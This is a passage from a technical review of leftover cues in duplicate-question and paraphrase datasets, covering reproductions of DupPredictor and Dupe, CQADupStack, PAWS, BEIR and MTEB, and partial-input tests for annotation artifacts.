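A model that relies on a leftover cue should do worse on data without that cue. Researchers can therefore expose a problem by rebuilding a published system, testing it on later data or moving it to another site. But a lower score doesn't identify the cause, because each of these changes several things at once:

- The new data may lack a cue that the model used, such as the duplicate notice.
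- The pairs may be harder, because the non-duplicates look more alike or the duplicates look less alike.
- The program may have to search a larger archive, which contains more wrong questions that could outrank the master.
- The subject may be different, so the model meets words and problems that it never saw in training.
- The researchers may have written the software or cleaned the text differently.

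The removal experiment on Ask Ubuntu avoided this difficulty by changing only the notice, which moved one network's score from 73.40% to 94.20%. Most of the studies below are less well controlled, but several rule out one or two possible causes.

### Rebuilding DupPredictor and Dupe

Silva and colleagues rebuilt both systems, which rank earlier Stack Overflow questions by their similarity to a new one. Neither original team had released its code, and the lead developers didn't reply to requests for clarification. Silva and colleagues took all their data from the March 2017 dump and filtered it by posting date to imitate the older collections.

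The rebuilt DupPredictor ranked the master question in the top 20 for 43.3% of 1,124 duplicates, compared with the published 63.8%. It ranked the master in the top 5 for 28.2%, compared with the published 42.3%.

Neither the size of the archive nor the choice of weights explains the difference between the two studies. The archive had about two million questions in both, and on the training duplicates the best of 50 weight settings scored 38.9%, while the published weights scored 38.2%.

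A lost cue could explain part of the gap. The original duplicates came from a 2012 dump, while the later group's include questions that users closed after the site stopped adding the notice to posts, so fewer of the later ones should contain it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the original DupPredictor scored 50.6% from titles alone, where the notice never appeared, which is still seven points higher than the complete rebuilt system.

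The duplicates may also have been harder. The later group didn't repeat the original hand check for wrong labels, and duplicates that users had found by 2012 were probably easier to recognize than those that took until 2017. Silva and colleagues say the cause remains unclear because both the software and the data differ.

The results for Dupe narrow things down a little more. This table shows recall-rate@20 for its BM25 keyword search alone, before the classifier re-sorts the results, and for the whole system:

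| Tag | Search, published | Search, rebuilt | Dupe, published | Dupe, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 47.5% | 14.5% | 66.1% | 38.3% |
| Python | 36.1% | 9.5% | 53.2% | 24.7% |
| C++ | 31.1% | 7.4% | 49.9% | 25.7% |
| Objective-C | 37.1% | 14.2% | 56.4% | 38.1% |
| HTML | 31.2% | 11.0% | 50.2% | 25.3% |
| Java | 35.1% | 9.3% | 53.0% | 28.0% |

The rebuilt Dupe scores 18 to 28.5 points lower than the original, and the search alone scores 20 to 33 points lower. On average, the full system beat the search by 18.5 points in the original study and by 19.0 points in the reproduction, so the classifier seems to have helped about as much as before, and whatever lowered the scores had already affected the search.

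BM25 doesn't learn from labels, but a notice containing the master's title would still improve its results. But both studies used questions posted up to September 2014 and found similar numbers of duplicates (130,888 and 134,261), so notices should be about equally common in the two collections, unless users later edited many of them out or one team's cleaning removed them. Silva and colleagues describe deleting HTML tags, but not the text between them. A difference in how the teams set up the search seems at least as likely an explanation. Such details can matter a lot. The group also tried two standard packages for the classifier and found one "far superior" to the other.

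The reproduction also reversed the ranking of the two systems. When the group limited the rebuilt DupPredictor to questions with the same tag, it beat the rebuilt Dupe at recall-rate@20 for all six tags, scoring 34% to 44%. The version of DupPredictor that Dupe's developers had built for comparison scored 31% to 41%. Two teams therefore independently got much less than 63.8% from this method, although both used a later collection.

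### Later years and an unexplained zero

Silva and colleagues then tested DupPredictor, without its topic feature, on larger archives. Each contains the questions posted before 10 January of the year shown:

| Year | Master in top 20 | Master in top 50 | Master in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 38.7% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| 2013 | 36.0% | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| 2014 | 0.0% | 30.2% | 46.3% |

The score for the original period was 42.7%. The declines in 2012 and 2013 are plausibly due to the growing archive, which by 2013 was almost three times its original size. The 2014 result is much stranger, because about 354 of the 1,172 masters ranked between 21st and 50th and none ranked in the top 20.

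The group blames the size of the archive and DupPredictor's reliance on word frequency. But these factors should lower masters in the ranking by varying amounts and leave at least a few near the top. Exact zeros also appear in the runs limited to one tag, such as the one for Python questions in 2014, where 22.6% of masters were in the top 10 but none were in the top 5.

The group added the word "Duplicate" to the titles of duplicate questions, and the paper doesn't say whether they removed it before scoring. The original developers had deleted it to avoid inflated scores. If the group left it in, it would probably lower scores in a ranking, because most masters aren't duplicates themselves and the added word would make a duplicate look more like other duplicates and less like its master.

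This explanation for the zeros is conjecture. The number of titles containing the word grew every year, so such questions could have filled the top of each list. But a master with nearly the same title as its duplicate should still outrank a question that shares only one word with the duplicate. A sorting bug could also produce exact zeros. The group published its code and data, so somebody could rerun the test without the added word. Until then, the 2014 result is poor evidence that the method stopped working.

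The rebuilt Dupe declined more gradually, losing three to seven points of recall-rate@20 between 2014 and 2016. The archive grew during this time, and a smaller share of duplicates would have contained the notice. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

### A dataset without its largest clusters

In another reproduction, *Prediction of Relatedness in Stack Overflow*, Xu, Shirani and colleagues found a specific fault in the data. They retested two programs that sort pairs of Stack Overflow threads (questions with all their answers) into four classes: duplicate, directly linked, indirectly linked (connected only through other threads) and isolated.

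The original dataset had 8,000 pairs of threads about the programming language Java. Its builders had treated the links between threads as a network and accidentally removed every cluster above a certain size, which they later confirmed. The remaining clusters were small and covered few topics. Xu and colleagues built a new dataset of 40,000 pairs that included the large clusters. These are the F1 scores of a convolutional network and an SVM on both:

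| Class | Network, old data | Network, new data | SVM, old data | SVM, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Direct link | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Indirect link | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Isolated | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The group used the released code for both programs, so differences in implementation are a less likely cause here than in the work on DupPredictor. The new set is five times as large, so a shortage of training data isn't the cause. But the new data also cover more topics and were cleaned more carefully, so the comparison doesn't show how much the missing clusters mattered.

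The SVM's 0.96 for indirect links is suspicious because these pairs are only loosely related, yet the SVM recognized them better than duplicates. If the old dataset drew its indirect pairs from a few small clusters, the same threads may have appeared in both training and test pairs, and the SVM could have learned to recognize them. This is only a guess, and the group didn't run a content-blind baseline, which might have tested it.

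Xu and colleagues also consider whether the links are essentially random, which would make them impossible for any program to predict. A check in *Question Relatedness on Stack Overflow*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes this unlikely. Three outside experts judged a sample of 96 pairs from its dataset and agreed with the labels 82% of the time. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the programs' limits than to bad labels.

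### The same problem with bug reports

Software developers have a similar task when they look for earlier reports of the same bug. Two studies of this task tested some of the rival causes more directly than the work on duplicate questions did.

Rakha, Bezemer and Hassan (2017), in *Revisiting the Performance Evaluation of Automated Approaches*, examined how much the searched archive matters. Earlier researchers had usually tested their programs only on reports from a short period, such as one year. This leaves fewer wrong candidates and excludes duplicates of much older reports, because a duplicate whose master falls outside the period no longer counts as one.

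Rakha and colleagues tested two programs on reports from Mozilla, Eclipse and OpenOffice, first in the usual way and then with every earlier report available. The usual method overestimated performance by a median of 17% to 42%, depending on the program, project and measure. For a program with a true recall-rate of 50%, that would mean a published score of roughly 59% to 71%. Scores can fall this much without the loss of any leftover cue, so a similar fall on a larger archive isn't evidence that the original score depended on one.

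In *Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) looked at the age of the data and at fields that users edit after filing a report. They tested three programs on Mozilla and Eclipse reports from 2012 to 2014 and from 2018 to 2020. The scores differed significantly between the periods in five of six comparisons. But the recent collections were much smaller (about 194,000 Mozilla reports, compared with 338,000 in the older collection), so age wasn't the only difference.

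Newer data can also change which program looks best. In earlier tests on reports from 2008 or before, SABD, a neural network, did better than REP, an older program that mostly matches words. On the 2018 to 2020 reports from six projects, REP's recall-rate@10 was on average 22.3% higher than SABD's.

Edited fields, however, made no statistically significant difference in any of the group's six comparisons between original and latest field values. The component field, which names the affected part of the software, had changed in almost a quarter of Mozilla reports, and the one-line summary had changed in about 12%.

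This is somewhat reassuring about using fields from a later date, but each comparison appears to use only ten values, recall-rate@1 to @10, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. These fields also matter little. When the group emptied the component field on Eclipse, REP's recall-rate@10 fell from 72.1% to 69.2%, and to 57.3% when they removed the description instead. Bugzilla, these projects' tracking system, doesn't let users edit the description, so nothing like Stack Exchange's duplicate notice can enter it later. The result therefore doesn't suggest that such a notice would be harmless.

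### From Quora to Ask Ubuntu

A site with no labeled duplicates may have to use a model trained elsewhere. Rodrigues and colleagues tested this by training four systems on Quora pairs and measuring their accuracy on Ask Ubuntu titles:

| System | Trained on Ask Ubuntu titles | Trained on Quora |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 72.35% | 57.63% |
| Advanced SVM | 70.87% | 53.50% |
| Hybrid network | 79.67% | 56.42% |
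| Convolutional network | 74.12% | 50.20% |

Guessing would score 50%, so almost nothing useful transferred. The duplicate notice can't have caused this, because neither Quora questions nor Ask Ubuntu titles contain it.

The word-overlap result suggests a simpler cause. This method learns only its threshold from the training pairs, and the best threshold was 0.1 on Quora and 0.016 on Ask Ubuntu titles. A pair with an overlap of 0.05 would count as a duplicate under the Ask Ubuntu threshold but not under the Quora one. The method lost almost 15 points because its threshold was wrong for the new site, and a few labeled Ask Ubuntu pairs might be enough to correct it.

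Both networks also compare a similarity score with a threshold, so some of their drop in accuracy may have the same cause. AUC could have shown how much, because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but Rodrigues and colleagues report only accuracy for this test.

The choice of non-duplicates may explain why the thresholds are so different. Quora's non-duplicates include related questions that share many words, while random pairs of Ask Ubuntu titles usually share almost none. This might also explain why systems did worse when trained and tested on Quora than on Ask Ubuntu titles. The hybrid network, for example, scored 71.48% on Quora. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the difference to Quora's wider range of subjects, but harder non-duplicates would also lower scores, and their datasets differ in both respects.

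### Between Stack Exchange sites

Transfer worked much better for Bogdanova and colleagues, who trained their 2015 network on 24,000 Ask Ubuntu pairs and tested it on Meta Stack Exchange. The network scored 83.35% with word embeddings made from Meta posts and 80.0% with embeddings made from Ask Ubuntu posts. When trained on 20,000 Meta pairs instead, it scored 92.68%.

The notice might explain why the network transferred so well. Both sites used the same software, and the group prepared the two datasets in the same way. If the notices were still in the text, a network that had learned to match a copied title on Ask Ubuntu could do the same on Meta without having learned anything about Meta's subjects.

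Nobody has tested this reading, and there are other explanations. The non-duplicates on both sites were probably random pairs, which are easy to reject, and users of both sites write about software. The transferred network also scored more than nine points lower than one trained on Meta, so it can't have relied only on a cue that was equally common and useful on both sites. A fairly simple test would be to score the transferred network separately on Meta duplicates closed before and after February 2013, since only the older ones should contain the notice. If the notice was responsible, the network should do much worse on the newer duplicates.

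Jabbar, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *On Generality and Knowledge Transferability in Cross-Domain Duplicate Question Detection*, used only question titles, which avoids the notice. Their best AUCs were 94.1% on Quora, 65.5% on Ask Ubuntu and 58.1% on the Stack Exchange site about the English language. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and these figures aren't comparable with the accuracies above.

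The group also started some networks with parameters learned on Quora, then trained some or all of their layers further on the new site. This didn't help on Ask Ubuntu. On the English site, it gave the 58.1%, slightly better than the 56.2% from a method based on decision trees. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the meaning of "duplicate" depends on the site. Their example pairs a question about where to eat pizza with one about the closest Italian restaurant. The pair's similarity score was 6% with a model trained on Quora and 46% with one trained on Stack Exchange.

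That conclusion is plausible, since Stack Exchange and Quora define duplicates differently. But it doesn't explain the low Ask Ubuntu score, because even models trained on Ask Ubuntu scored low there. Rodrigues and colleagues had reached almost 80% accuracy on balanced pairs of titles from the same site. Jabbar and colleagues say forum moderators labeled both the duplicates and the non-duplicates. If so, the non-duplicates probably weren't random pairs, and they may have been much harder to tell from duplicates.

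The Quora score could be too high for a different reason. The tree-based method that reached 94.1% used more than 40 features, including "graph based structural question similarity distances", which the paper doesn't explain. If the group computed these from the network of Quora pairs, they would contain the pairing pattern. The phrase could also refer to sentence structure, in which case the features wouldn't have this problem.

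Kamienski, Hindle and Bezemer got a more encouraging result in *Analyzing Techniques for Duplicate Question Detection on Q&A Websites for Game Developers*. They used June 2021 data from the Game Development site and two sets of Stack Overflow questions, one about games and one about general programming. Their models combined several measures of similarity between questions, and moving a model from one collection to another caused "little to no decrease" in performance.

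This transfer was easier than the one from Quora because the subjects were related and all the questions came from Stack Exchange sites with the same policy on duplicates. The models also learned how to combine similarity scores rather than which words to look for, and the group measured recall-rate, which needs no threshold. A shared notice is possible here too, but most of the duplicates in a 2021 dump probably date from after the site stopped writing notices into questions. Kamienski and colleagues' result therefore makes it more believable that models can transfer between Stack Exchange sites without the notice, at least when the subjects are close.

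## Datasets built to keep the cues out, and how current models score on them

When a rebuilt system scores lower on new data, it is hard to tell which of several changes caused the drop. Some dataset builders have tried to avoid this problem by keeping the cues out from the start. CQADupStack was designed to keep out the duplicate notice and badly chosen non-duplicates. PAWS was designed to keep models from scoring well by calling any two questions with the same words duplicates. Researchers still use both, but the most popular version of CQADupStack seems to lack part of the original's protection.

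### Building CQADupStack

Hoogeveen and colleagues started from the Stack Exchange dump of 26 September 2014 and looked for forums with at least 10,000 threads and 500 labeled duplicates. Twenty qualified. Seven of these turned out to have too few duplicates for a proper test set, and Stack Overflow was too large, because its 7.2 million threads would have produced about 26 trillion pairs. The other twelve forums have 470,344 threads between them. The group then made four choices that affect leftover cues:

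1. They released the text in its raw form, so any notices are still in it. For their own experiments, they deleted mentions of possible duplicates and replaced links to other Stack Exchange threads with a placeholder. The first step removes the notice, and the second removes addresses that could identify the master question.
2. For ranking, they used the newest questions as test questions and the older ones as the archive to search. A program therefore can't return a master that didn't exist yet.
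3. For classification, they chose a cutoff date for each forum. Training pairs contain only questions from before that date, and test pairs only questions from after it. A program can't do well by remembering that a certain question, such as the one about web hosting, has many duplicates. The drawback is that every duplicate pair that straddles the date is lost.
4. They paired each question with every earlier one, so the choice of non-duplicates can't give away the label.

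The last choice makes the test sets very large, with 317 million pairs in the one for the TeX forum. The group therefore also supplies small test sets with ten non-duplicates for each duplicate, for which the majority baseline is 91%.

BM25 scored highest of three keyword-based methods on the ranking task, with a mean average precision of 0.17. For a question with one master, average precision is 1 divided by the master's rank, so a master ranked first gives 1 and one ranked fifth gives 0.2. The mean covers all test questions that have a duplicate in the archive. BM25's scores ranged from 0.07 on the TeX and WordPress forums to 0.32 on the gaming forum.

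A mean average precision of 0.17 can't be compared with the 70% to 90% accuracies on balanced pairs. Guessing gets 50% on balanced pairs, while ranking an archive of 30,000 questions at random gives a mean average precision of about 0.0004. If a program always ranked the master above 99.9% of the other questions in that archive, about 30 questions would still be ahead of it, for an average precision of 0.03.

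### Duplicates that nobody labeled

None of these choices helps if the labels are wrong. In 2016, Hoogeveen and colleagues drew 50 duplicate pairs and 50 other pairs from each forum, and one of the researchers judged all 1,200 pairs without seeing the labels. She disagreed with 72 of the 600 duplicate labels. After seeing the labels, she still disagreed with only two.

The group concludes that the duplicate labels are very reliable. The second round is weaker evidence than the first, because somebody who has just seen the label may be too willing to accept it. But the forum users probably knew more than she did in many cases. Ten of the 72 disagreements were about Mathematica, a specialized computing program, and she eventually accepted all ten labels. Users had withdrawn or changed only 329 of the 24,455 duplicate labels they had given on these forums.

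Missing labels are a bigger problem. Of the 600 pairs without a duplicate label, the annotator still considered six (1%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 3%) to be duplicates after the second round. At a rate of 1%, the 3.9 billion pairs in the test and development sets would include 39 million missing labels.

That total is hard to believe because it works out to about 336 unlabeled duplicates for each of the 116,544 test and development questions, on forums where a question that has duplicates usually has only one. A few generous judgments would be enough to produce the 1%, and the interval includes zero.

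The group's two targeted searches are a better guide. In the first, the group took questions that users had marked as duplicates of several others and checked whether those others were also duplicates of each other. Of 112 sampled pairs not labeled as duplicates, about 68% should have been, 21% should not have been, and 11% were unclear. In the second, the group ran three search methods and sampled 100 cases in which all three ranked the same unlabeled question first. About 15% were possible duplicates. Together, the searches would add roughly 3,100 duplicates to the 7,040 labeled ones in the test and development sets, an increase of 45%.

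Missing labels can lower a good model's score. Suppose two earlier questions would both answer a new one, but users linked only one of them. A model that ranks the unlabeled question first and the linked one second gets an average precision of 0.5, while a model that misses the unlabeled question and ranks the linked one first gets 1.

This can also favor one kind of program over another. If users find duplicates by searching for keywords, they will mostly miss the ones with different wording, and a model that finds those will get no credit for it. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on a collection of COVID-19 research papers by judging 980 results that the original annotators had never seen. The score of BM25, a keyword search method, rose from 0.656 to 0.668, while that of ANCE, a neural search model, rose from 0.654 to 0.735, putting ANCE clearly ahead.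 Nobody appears to have repeated this on CQADupStack, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### PAWS and the order of words

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) dealt with a cue in the wording itself. They found about 1,000 pairs in Quora's dataset in which both questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those pairs were duplicates. Training on this data does little to teach a model that "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are different questions.

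They made new pairs from Quora questions as follows:

1. Software labels each word with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organization.
2. It swaps words or phrases that have the same label, and a language model picks the most natural result. Only about 3% of the questions gave a usable one.
3. People correct or reject the new question without seeing the original.
4. Five people judge whether the two questions mean the same, and the pair stays in the main dataset only if at least four agree.
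5. Software randomly changes which question comes first, so that the order doesn't reveal which one is artificial.

The Quora part of PAWS has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. A larger part comes from Wikipedia. Swapping words in Wikipedia sentences changed the meaning in 88% of the pairs. To get more paraphrases, PAWS used software to translate sentences into German and back, which kept the meaning in 95% of cases. This could have created a new cue, because a model could guess the label by recognizing whether a sentence had been made by swapping or by translation. To make this harder, PAWS also includes pairs that match a swapped sentence with a translated one.

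This table shows the accuracy of five of their six models on Quora's own test set and on the Quora part of PAWS:

| Model | Quora | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (mostly ignores order) | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| LSTM that reads in both directions | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DecAtt (compares words across the pair) | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN (compares words in context) | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
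| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Only DIIN and BERT learned enough to beat the majority baseline of about 70%. The test set has only 677 pairs, so BERT's score has a margin of error of almost three points either way, but this is small compared with the change of more than 50 points.

BERT still scored 90.5% on Quora after the extra training. It was clearly able to use word order, but the Quora pairs had too rarely required it. A Quora score of 90% is therefore very little evidence of whether a model uses word order.

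Some of what the models learned from PAWS was specific to the part they trained on. The group trained DIIN on Quora questions and the Quora part of PAWS, then tested it on the Wikipedia part. It scored 70.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall at every threshold, compared with 46.0% without any PAWS training and 92.9% after training on Wikipedia pairs.

The group also left pairs of identical sentences in the training data, about 8% of the total. A model trained without them gave identical sentences low similarity scores. It had apparently learned to treat nearly identical wording as a sign of different meaning, a shortcut like the one PAWS was meant to remove.

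Models trained only on Quora pairs still did poorly on PAWS in the 2025 InterpoLL experiments. This result reflects their Quora training and doesn't show the limit of what general-purpose language models could do in 2026. Those models don't need Quora training first, and many may have had the PAWS pairs, public since 2019, in their training data.

PAWS also tests only pairs that share nearly all their words, whereas the Ask Ubuntu questions about a failed Skype download and about Windows software share almost none. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collects paraphrases with as little word overlap as possible. If a model passed both tests, its success would be harder to explain by word overlap, though neither tests whether two questions have the same answer.

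### Quora and CQADupStack as search benchmarks

Most researchers now encounter these datasets in larger benchmarks. BEIR tests search programs on 18 datasets, including Quora and CQADupStack, and is meant for programs that haven't trained on them. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) combines BEIR with other tasks to compare embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. *MMTEB* (2025) extends MTEB to more languages and adds a second English version. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes MTEB as the de facto reference leaderboard for such models.

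MTEB uses duplicate questions in three ways. In retrieval, a model searches a whole archive. In reranking, it sorts a short list of relevant and irrelevant texts, as with the Ask Ubuntu data. In pair classification, it scores ready-made pairs. Reranking and pair classification require someone to choose the negative examples, so selection bias can return.

The retrieval version of Quora's data avoids much of the pairing problem. Thakur and colleagues split the questions so that none appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. A model has to search 522,931 questions for the duplicates of each test question, so the non-duplicate pairs that Quora added matter little.

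They also inferred extra duplicate pairs from chains of duplicates, as Chen, Ji and Evans did. This fills in some missing labels but can add wrong ones. In the 2016 check, 21% of the comparable pairs on Stack Exchange weren't duplicates. Such errors may be rarer on Quora because its definition of a duplicate is stricter.

BEIR's main measure is nDCG@10. A duplicate in first place earns 1 point, in second place 0.63 and in tenth place 0.29, and the total is divided by the highest total possible. These were some of the scores in 2021:

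| Method | Quora | CQADupStack |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.789 | 0.299 |
| ANCE (compares embeddings) | 0.852 | 0.296 |
| ColBERT (compares embeddings word by word) | 0.854 | 0.350 |
| BM25, with a neural network reordering the top 100 | 0.825 | 0.370 |

Keyword search does very well on Quora, because most duplicates there share words and most of the other half a million questions are about something else. Quora is therefore a poor test of whether a model can tell two similar questions apart.

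### Does the notice survive in the benchmark text?

According to the Hoogeveen group's instructions, the CQADupStack script removes the notices only if the user calls its cleaning function. A user who requests a question's body without calling that function gets the raw text.

At least one duplicate notice made it into a benchmark. hakari-bench's *NanoMTEB-v2 / cqadupstack_gaming* describes a sample of the MTEB gaming data and prints three examples. In one, the search text is "How can a monk tank effectively for a group?" The document a model should find has a different title, followed by "Possible Duplicate:" and the exact search text, so a program can find it by looking for that text. The page for the Unix forum, *NanoMTEB-v2 / cqadupstack_unix*, states that documents often contain "duplicate markers", though none of its three examples contains one.

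The monk example also reverses the direction of a real search. When somebody posts a new question, a site needs to find the older one. In the example, the notice is in the newer question, so the search text must be the title of the older one.

The size of the BEIR version suggests that the date order was lost throughout. It has 13,145 search texts and 457,199 documents, a total of 470,344, which is exactly the number of threads in CQADupStack. The documents therefore seem to include every thread that isn't a search text, whatever its date. Thakur and colleagues write that they used the original test split, but that split has only about 3,300 questions with a duplicate. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) lists 23,703 relevance labels for this version, close to the 24,045 labeled duplicate pairs in all of CQADupStack.

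The original test questions were the newest ones, and most of them are probably too recent to contain the notice. The BEIR version also includes the older duplicates, so the notice is a greater risk there.

The BM25 scores are compatible with a leak. In 2015, with the notices removed, BM25's average nDCG across the twelve forums was about 0.19. In BEIR it was 0.299. The two forums with recent sample scores show a similar difference:

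| Test | Gaming | Unix |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, 2015, notices removed | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| BM25, hakari-bench sample | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Embedding model, hakari-bench sample | 0.64 | 0.51 |

But the tests also differ in collection size, search direction and software. Each sample has 200 search texts and only 10,000 documents, compared with about 35,000 in the 2015 archives, so fewer wrong answers can outrank the right one. It is unclear how many of the benchmark's documents contain a notice and how much this raises scores. Running the original cleaning function on the BEIR text and repeating the BM25 test would answer most of this question.

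The embedding model in the table, harrier_oss_v1_270m, has 270 million parameters, judging by its name. It scores 11 to 13 points higher than BM25. A notice would help both methods, so this lead is some evidence that the model handles different wording better. Larger models could score quite differently on the full benchmark.

### Training on the same duplicate links

Models may already be familiar with the data in BEIR, which is meant to test them on unfamiliar data. A version of Quora's file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, groups each question with a duplicate and several similar non-duplicates, a convenient format for training embedding models. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "cqadupstack"* offers a processed copy of CQADupStack with examples labeled "train". MTEB's *StackOverflowDupQuestions* has 19,847 training examples and 2,992 test examples, all from the same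 site.

Training data can overlap directly with the test sets. A model trained on all of Quora's pairs has seen the pairs from which BEIR made its test set, even though BEIR's own training and test questions don't overlap. Anyone who collects duplicate links from a later Stack Exchange dump will get most of the links in CQADupStack unless they filter them out. hakari-bench recommends Stack Exchange duplicates as training data and warns users to leave out the test pairs, but lists this overlap as "not audited".

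The 2022 MTEB results hint that such training matters. The three best models at reranking were MPNet and two versions of MiniLM, averaging 58.0 to 59.4. All three are small, yet they beat models with billions of parameters, the best of which scored 56.7. At retrieval they scored at most 43.8, clearly behind the leader's 50.3. Two of the four reranking datasets consist of duplicate questions, from Ask Ubuntu and Stack Overflow. Muennighoff and colleagues report that MPNet and MiniLM were trained on a wide variety of datasets. If those datasets included duplicate links, that could explain the pattern, but the models may just be better with short texts.

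This kind of overlap differs from the usual leftover cue because learning from real duplicates can make a model better at finding new ones. But a test on the same links can't separate that skill from memory. Testing on duplicates that users linked after the model's training cutoff would help separate the two.

### What language models get to read

Many recent embedding models are large language models adapted to produce embeddings, and they usually get a short instruction along with the text. In *PromptEmbedder* (2026), the instruction for Quora is to find questions with an equivalent meaning, and the one for the TeX forum in CQADupStack is to represent a question's title in order to find a duplicate title. In *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025), the Ask Ubuntu instruction is to find duplicate questions from that forum. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional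 Reconstruction* (2025) includes two duplicate-question datasets among the 15 tasks it uses for detailed comparisons.

For CQADupStack, the BEIR format gives the model the title of one question and the titles and bodies of the others. Tags, votes, dates and user records aren't part of the input, so they can't directly reveal the label. The body can still reveal it if it contains a duplicate notice.

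*Duplicate Question Retrieval and Confirmation Time Prediction in Software Communities* (2023) combines embeddings of titles and bodies with 64 numbers that describe a question's position in a network of questions. If the network comes from a later dump, it may include links that users added because they had recognized the duplicate.

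## How such cues are found, and the same fault in other language benchmarks

The duplicate notice in the printed gaming example about the monk is easy to see. Most leftover cues are much harder to see, because each one only makes a label somewhat more likely. Researchers have developed several tests for such cues, mostly on tasks other than duplicate detection. All of them would work on duplicate questions too, but they detect different kinds of cues.

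### Hiding part of the input

In natural language inference, the task behind SNLI and MultiNLI, the first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. In 2018, two groups found that a program that reads only the hypothesis could often predict the label, which it shouldn't be able to do without the premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% for familiar genres and 52.3% for new ones, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

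They attribute this to the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a scene, writers often used "nobody" or "no", or described somebody sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that followed from the scene, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For the neutral label, they tended to add a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors" and described puppies running "to catch a stick".

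Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. It beat the majority baseline on six of them and matched it on the other four. These are eight of the ten:

| Dataset | Where the pairs came from | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
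| MultiNLI, familiar genres | People wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Software converted another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | People labeled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labeled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Software converted another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | People labeled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Software converted another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |

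Software-generated text can also have this problem. On SPR, which software assembled from templates, the network beat the best published system (80.6%) without using the premises.

The equivalent test for duplicates is to give a classifier only one question from each pair. This test would easily reveal the duplicate notice. Suppose every flagged question in the Ask Ubuntu data has its notice, and the classifier always reads the newer question of a duplicate pair. It would recognize all the duplicates and misclassify only the 10% or so of random questions that are duplicates of something else, for a score of about 95%. If half of the flagged questions had the notice, the score would be about 72%.

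On Quora, the test would probably detect part of the pairing pattern. Counting how often one question of a pair occurs gave an accuracy of 66% to 70%, and a text classifier could learn some of this if the same questions appear in both training and test pairs. But the test would miss cues that exist only in the combination of two questions, such as matching tags or the number of partners the two questions share.

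A score near chance therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with invented and real data. In one set of its examples, the hypothesis that a boy is crying appears with two different labels, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label. But every example whose premise mentions a camera is labeled "contradiction", presumably because people smile at cameras. Only a model that also reads the premise can use this shortcut.

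A score above chance isn't always a fault, either. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often pick the right answer in popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Given the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling and answer that. The second way is less worrying because the model has in effect answered the real question. To tell the two apart, *BenchMarker* has models guess the missing question after they answer, and another model checks whether the guess means the same as the original.

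Duplicate data has a similar ambiguity, since some kinds of question really do attract more repeats.

### Counting how much a phrase gives away

A partial-input score shows that a cue exists but not what it is, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes. Word counts can help with that. The usual measures come from Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, who defined them for a task with two answer options. Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) adapted them to a Czech fact-checking dataset in which each text has one label, and their version also suits question pairs:

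- **Productivity** is the share of the examples containing a cue that have the cue's most common label.
- **Coverage** is the share of all examples that contain the cue.

Suppose a balanced set has 1,000 pairs, and a phrase occurs in 450 of the 500 duplicates and 50 of the 500 non-duplicates. The phrase occurs in 500 pairs, of which 450 are duplicates, so its productivity is 450/500 = 0.90. Its coverage is 500/1,000 = 0.50.

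The rule "duplicate if the phrase occurs" gets 450 duplicates and 450 non-duplicates right, for an accuracy of 90%. For any cue that favors duplicates in a balanced set, this accuracy follows from the two measures:

accuracy = ½ + coverage × (2 × productivity − 1)

If the phrase occurred in only 45 duplicates and 5 non-duplicates, its productivity would still be 0.90, but its coverage would be 0.05 and the rule would score only 54%. A cue affects a score much only when both its productivity and its coverage are high. Ullrich and colleagues therefore rank cues by the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.64 for the common phrase and 0.09 for the rare one.

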